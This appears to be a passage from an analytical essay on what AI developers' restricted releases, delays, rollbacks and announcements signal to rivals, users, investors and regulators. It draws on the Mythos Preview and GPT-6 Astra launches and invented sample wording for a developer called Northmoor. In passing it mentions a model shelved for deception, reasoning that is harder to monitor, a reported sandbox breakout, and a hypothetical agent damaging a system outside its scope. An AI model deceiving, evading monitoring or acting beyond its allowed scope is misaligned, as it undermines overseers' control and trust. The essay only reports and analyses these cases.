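If limiting access is so costly that only 5% of publicity-seekers do it, the same calculation gives about a 95% chance that a developer who does it is concerned. How much the observer learns depends on the ratio of the rate among concerned developers to the rate among publicity-seekers, which is 3 in the first case and 18 in the second. If concerned developers also limited access only 5% of the time, the observer would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was.

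People who agree on these rates can still reach different conclusions. A sceptic who starts at 20% will end at 43% in the first case and 82% in the second.

The rates can also change as companies learn what outsiders reward. Suppose 80% of publicity-seekers begin to limit their models because it worked for another company. An observer who was 50% sure that a company wasn't seeking publicity should then become only 53% sure when it limits a model. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) calls this problem gamification. By the end of 2026, three large developers had restricted models to cyber defenders, so another such launch should have impressed observers less than the first.

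A company can easily be both concerned and seeking publicity, though the example assumes it must be one or the other. If it is both, it helps to ask whether it would have limited the model without the publicity.

### Three acts and three audiences

Rosenstock also stresses that the same signal can mean different things to different audiences. The table shows what each audience can reasonably infer from the announcement alone.

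| Act | Rivals | Users | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer limits access | Someone has probably built a model with these abilities, so others may be able to. | A more capable version may exist than the one they can buy. The reason could be safety, capacity or price. | The developer considers the model risky, or wants others to think so. Either is a reason to ask for the test records. |
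| The developer declares the phase complete | It probably expects to sell more widely soon. | The terms of access will change. This doesn't mean that their own software is safer. | It is time to compare the results with the original goal. |
| The developer rolls back access | Their own models may have the same fault, and some customers may be looking for a substitute. | They need a fallback. The developer will sometimes act against its short-term commercial interest. | Someone found a fault. It remains unclear whether the developer would have acted without outside pressure. |

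Withdrawing a model is stronger evidence of a developer's caution when the developer found the fault itself and nobody else knows about it, because the developer could have left the model in use. Once a fault is public, careful and careless companies will both withdraw the model, so the withdrawal barely distinguishes them.

Regulators should be careful with incident counts. A developer with good monitoring will report more incidents than one that doesn't monitor, so a regulator that punishes every disclosure will teach developers to monitor less.

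### Rivals and markets in April

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defenders. The company planned to expand its programme for vetted defenders to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, objected to any company "picking winners and losers" among defenders.

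The claim that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic is an inference. OpenAI had started its programme earlier in the year, some of its partners had already complained that its models refused legitimate work, and it probably did not prepare a new model variant in a week. Mythos may have influenced the timing and the sales pitch more than the product. The companies also differed less than Matin's remark suggests, since OpenAI gave the new model first to a limited group of vetted firms and researchers.

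The evidence of a direct reaction is better for 2022. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023. In mid-November, rumours that Anthropic was working on one led Altman to order staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, according to unnamed people quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. If this account is right, Anthropic's restraint in releasing its product did not slow OpenAI, because rumours that the product existed were enough to make OpenAI react.

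Investors also seem to have paid more attention to the capability than to the restriction, but they couldn't agree on what it meant for security companies:

- On 27 March, an unsecured store of data exposed details of Mythos, and shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and other security firms fell sharply. Kumaresan (2026), in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*, also reported the opposite argument, that such a model might increase threats without reducing the need for security products.
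- On 7 April, when Anthropic named both firms as Glasswing partners, their shares surged. CrowdStrike had its best day in more than six months, according to Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge*.
- On 9 April, CrowdStrike fell 7.5% and Palo Alto Networks 3.9%, although the broader market rose. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* linked the fall to renewed worry about what Mythos could do.

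The rise on 7 April might suggest that investors valued early access, but JPMorgan had also named Palo Alto Networks its top pick in the sector, which may explain part of the rise. Two days later, shares in the two partners fell by an average of 5.7%, compared with 9.0% for the five other companies in CRN's report. That comparison is also weak evidence, because CRN chose companies whose shares had fallen, and analysts had been divided about one of them, Zscaler, for separate reasons.

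### Officials' reactions

On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). That report relied on unnamed sources, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) notes that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television.

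The meeting shows that senior officials took the risk seriously, but not that they had tested the model or verified Anthropic's claims. Hassett said the bankers were already in town for other meetings, so this one was easier to arrange than a special trip to Washington. The timing suggests that officials knew about Mythos before the public announcement, perhaps from the March leak or from Anthropic.

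A developer that calls its model dangerous also gives the government a reason to control it. Anthropic's warnings may have made it easier for officials to justify the June order, though nobody has shown that they caused it. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati described growing industry confusion about the government's wish to review models before release in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. OpenAI's limited launch was therefore better evidence of what the government wanted than of OpenAI's caution. A developer that limits a model at the government's request should say so, or outsiders will credit or blame it for the government's decision.

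### Users' anger over Astra

OpenAI gave customers two conflicting messages when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. But only a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme could use the model that day, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Everyone else was due to get access in "the coming days".

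Infobae's *Sam Altman se disculpó por el lanzamiento “caótico” de GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that subscribers on the expensive Pro plan were particularly annoyed because they usually get new products early. When Altman promised a wider release soon, one user asked whether that meant next week, tomorrow or the weekend. Altman said he hoped for the weekend but couldn't promise it.

Sam Altman also apologised for Astra's "messy rollout". Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for OpenAI's coding tool Codex, offered paying users one "banked reset" for each day they lacked Astra, apparently a refill of their usage allowance to save for later. Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout* reported mixed replies. One user was happy to wait a week or two on those terms, while another praised the launch strategy but called the relationship "unhealthy as hell". OpenAI soon extended the rollout to the cheaper Plus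 plan and to Business customers, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*.

These complaints came from people who chose to post, so they don't show how most subscribers felt. The posts reporters quoted were mainly about the missing date and the order of the queue. OpenAI had said Pro subscribers would get access first, which made the wait seem to be about price and capacity, even though the launch had also been late for safety reasons. OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by publishing a date by which each plan would get access and explaining the reason for each stage.

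The compensation made OpenAI's promise more credible because each day of delay now cost the company something. Such compensation works well when a company has already judged a model ready and only has to deliver it. It would be a bad idea for a limit that exists for safety, because the daily expense would pressure the company to lift the limit before its safeguards were ready.

### Reactions to the pauses and the shelved release

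OpenAI delayed Astra in August and spent several extra weeks on safety, but this did not win over its critics. Infobae relayed a report in The Verge that safety advocates still criticised the company after it acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of other models. The delay was meant to make the launch safer, but people who already distrust a developer may learn little from a pause if they can't see what the developer fixed.

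A company's other decisions can also obscure the message a delay sends. Within days of announcing its delay, OpenAI gave vetted defenders the less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber and let firms such as IBM and Accenture build its models into security products, Axios reported. CSET calls sending several signals at once multivalent signalling, and warns that the signals can contradict each other. The delay was consistent with this expansion of access, but someone who read only the headlines could easily have thought that OpenAI was slowing down and speeding up in the same week.

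The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September was probably a stronger signal of concern. No customer had the model, so OpenAI could have blamed its schedule. Instead it admitted that the model had faults, including deception, which was unlikely to help it sell products. OpenAI gave up little, however, because it launched a successor within two months. The cancelled launch also didn't persuade the blogger thezvi to take the successor's test scores at face value.

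### The publicity critique

Critics of Anthropic's April announcement accused the company of using the claim "too dangerous to release" to advertise, to support a planned sale of shares to the public, and to hide a shortage of computing power.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sums up the first as "scare, hype, release". He traces the pattern to GPT-2 in 2019, whose announcement listed several people who later led Anthropic, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. Low (2026) relays a milder criticism, that Mythos was a real development and Anthropic was right to take it seriously, but that telling people they can't have something is also clever marketing.

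Marcus is right that the pattern has repeated, but a company with real concerns might also warn people, hold the model back while it built safeguards, and then release it. So the eventual release doesn't show whether the concerns were real. It would be more useful to know whether the company met a condition it set beforehand, but Anthropic's condition was too vague to check.

The second accusation relies on timing. Latent Space's *Anthropic @ $30B ARR, Project GlassWing and Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) noted that Anthropic had just reported annualised revenue of $30 billion, up from $19 billion in March, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares. It joked that a master tactician could hardly have found a better story for investors. The documented timing shows only that Anthropic stood to benefit.

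Some of Anthropic's defenders replied that holding back Mythos was a costly signal. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, argued that the model could have pushed the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars, so withholding it was a serious sacrifice. *against credulous ai hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that he hadn't explained this figure or considered that the model might not have been ready to sell.

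By a rough calculation, the sacrifice was smaller. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. The company's revenue was running at $30 billion a year, so even if an unrestricted launch had immediately doubled it, the delay would have cost about $5.2 billion. That is still a lot to pay for publicity, and in April Anthropic couldn't be sure the delay would be so short.

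The third accusation, if true, would mean the cost was even lower, because a company can't lose sales that it lacks the computers to serve. Commentators quoted by Latent Space suggested in April that Anthropic might lack the capacity to offer Mythos widely, or might plan to transfer its abilities to a cheaper model first. Some evidence supports the idea of a shortage. The White House raised computing capacity as an issue that month, and in June Anthropic wasn't sure it had enough for Fable. But Anthropic could have had both a shortage and a real safety concern, and a shortage wouldn't explain why it blocked so many cybersecurity requests after it had opened the model to the public.

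Latent Space also pointed out that rapid growth makes it easier for a company to hold a model back. The same delay would therefore be a stronger signal from a struggling company than from a rich one. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem between states, where a penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer.

### What independent tests can answer

Checks by outsiders address part of the critique, because they make it hard to argue that Anthropic made up the model's ability to find flaws. Willison traced the OpenBSD flaw through public records, and Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaws it found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla was a partner, but it maintains Firefox and had little reason to change working code.

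These decisions are weaker evidence that the model was uniquely dangerous. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* found that security experts agreed its abilities mattered, but some did not accept the most alarming claims. Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work on simplified tasks, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. The simplification matters a lot, because much of the difficulty is finding the few suspicious lines of code among millions.

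Keeping a model from the public also makes exaggeration harder to detect. According to Latent Space, some researchers suspected that Mythos had memorised some of the benchmark answers, but they couldn't check without access to the model. Dramatic stories spread faster than corrections. Many people repeated Anthropic's account that Mythos had broken out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher. One commentator pointed out that someone had told the model to send the email, which makes that step much less surprising.

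A developer can reduce this problem by letting independent testers use the restricted model and publish their findings without the developer's approval. A developer that exaggerates its claims then risks being exposed.

Testing the model can't show why the company limited it. Rosenstock warns against assuming that every misleading signal is deliberate, because people can draw false conclusions the sender never intended. For an observer who began undecided, the 75% in the worked example seems more reasonable than 95%, because Anthropic gave up some revenue but also gained publicity and may have been short of computers. The claim that concern played no part is harder to defend, since Anthropic kept restrictions on Fable that annoyed paying customers.

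### The news that a capability is attainable

When a company announces a restricted model, rivals learn that somebody has succeeded in building one. Suppose another company is considering a $1 billion project that would earn $3 billion if it worked. If the company estimates a 20% chance of success, the expected return is $600 million, which is less than the cost, so it won't invest. If the announcement leads it to raise that estimate to 50%, the expected return becomes $1.5 billion and the project looks worthwhile. The announcement can change the decision even if it reveals nothing about how to build the model.

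Attackers can draw the same conclusion. A criminal group that reads about a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD learns that old, well-reviewed code is worth searching with whatever model it can get.

Foreign governments may see a company's model as part of its country's power. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers discussed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that plays the board game Go. The military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to those of the American state. A programme that begins with American companies and later reviews some applicants jointly with the US government will probably strengthen that impression, even if its only purpose is to repair software.

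Keeping a model secret is not always realistic. The March leak exposed Mythos eleven days before Anthropic announced it, and maintainers needed to know why they would soon receive so many reports. But CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* stresses that a developer also chooses how to reveal a capability and through which channels. The developer could give detailed results to testers, maintainers and regulators first, and tell the public only what the model can do, who has it and why. Rivals would still learn that such a model exists, but they would get fewer clues about which methods to copy.

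### False reassurance in the word "complete"

People can easily take "complete" to mean "safe". When a developer announces that a project to secure hospital software is complete, it may mean only that the trial period has ended, and some flaws may still have no patch. A hospital manager who reads the announcement may conclude that the flaws are gone and postpone an update.

Observers also learn little when a developer calls a project "complete", because a developer can easily say so even if the project failed. Suppose 95% of developers whose project succeeded would call it complete, and 90% of those whose project failed would do the same. An observer who initially thought success and failure equally likely should raise the probability of success only to 51%. A result compared with a numerical target that the developer promised beforehand is much more informative, because a developer that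 missed the target would have to admit it or lie.

Anthropic avoided the mistake of declaring Glasswing finished when it moved the members into a standing programme. But announcing new access tiers can reassure people in the same way if they aren't also told that most of the flaws reported to maintainers still had no recorded patch.

The same problem arises after a rollback. Customers who read "Access restored" learn that they can use the model, but not whether the developer repaired the fault, added monitoring or decided to accept the risk. Some will need to know which before they reconnect the model to anything important.

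### What an announcement should state

An announcement is easiest to check if it makes claims that an outsider could prove wrong. The developer should name the test it used, whether the safeguards were on, which other models it compared and who repeated the result. Commentators repeated a claim that Mythos could speed up AI research 400 times, until the researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that writing one piece of code that runs 400 times faster than a baseline is very different from speeding up research by that much.

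The developer should also list every reason for a limit, including commercial ones. Admitting to a shortage of computers makes an announcement less impressive, but it lets readers judge how much the developer gives up by limiting access. A promise is more credible if breaking it harms the developer, so it can set a penalty for missing its own deadlines.

Some details have to stay private, such as unfixed flaws and the names of users attackers might target. The developer can say what it is withholding and which independent tester has seen it.

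Northmoor could use the wording below for Tern 4. All the results are invented.

| Subject | Wording that nobody can check | Northmoor's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the limit | "We are taking a responsible approach." | "Tern 4 can write working exploits, so we are vetting users. We also have computers for only about 40 organisations." |
| Ability | "Tern 4 outperforms most experts." | "With safeguards off, Tern 4 found 31 of 50 recent flaws in hospital software. Tern 3 found 12, and the best open-weight model 15. An outside tester repeated the test and may publish its own report." |
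| Commercial interest | No mention | "We plan to seek new investment before October 2027." |
| Wider access | "We will expand when we are confident." | "We will consider 15 more organisations after 180,000 runs without an incident. Our published conditions on safeguards and outside testing also apply." |
| End of the phase | "The programme is complete." | "The limited phase ended on 30 July. Users patched 430 of the 512 serious flaws they had confirmed by 16 April. That is 84%, so we missed our goal of 90%." |
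| Rollback | "We have paused access out of caution." | "We shut Tern 4 down at 02:10 UTC because an agent damaged a system outside its scope. Access will begin to return when we have explained the cause and an outsider has tested the repair." |
| Penalty for lateness | No mention | "If our final report is late, we will admit nobody to Tern 5 until we publish it." |
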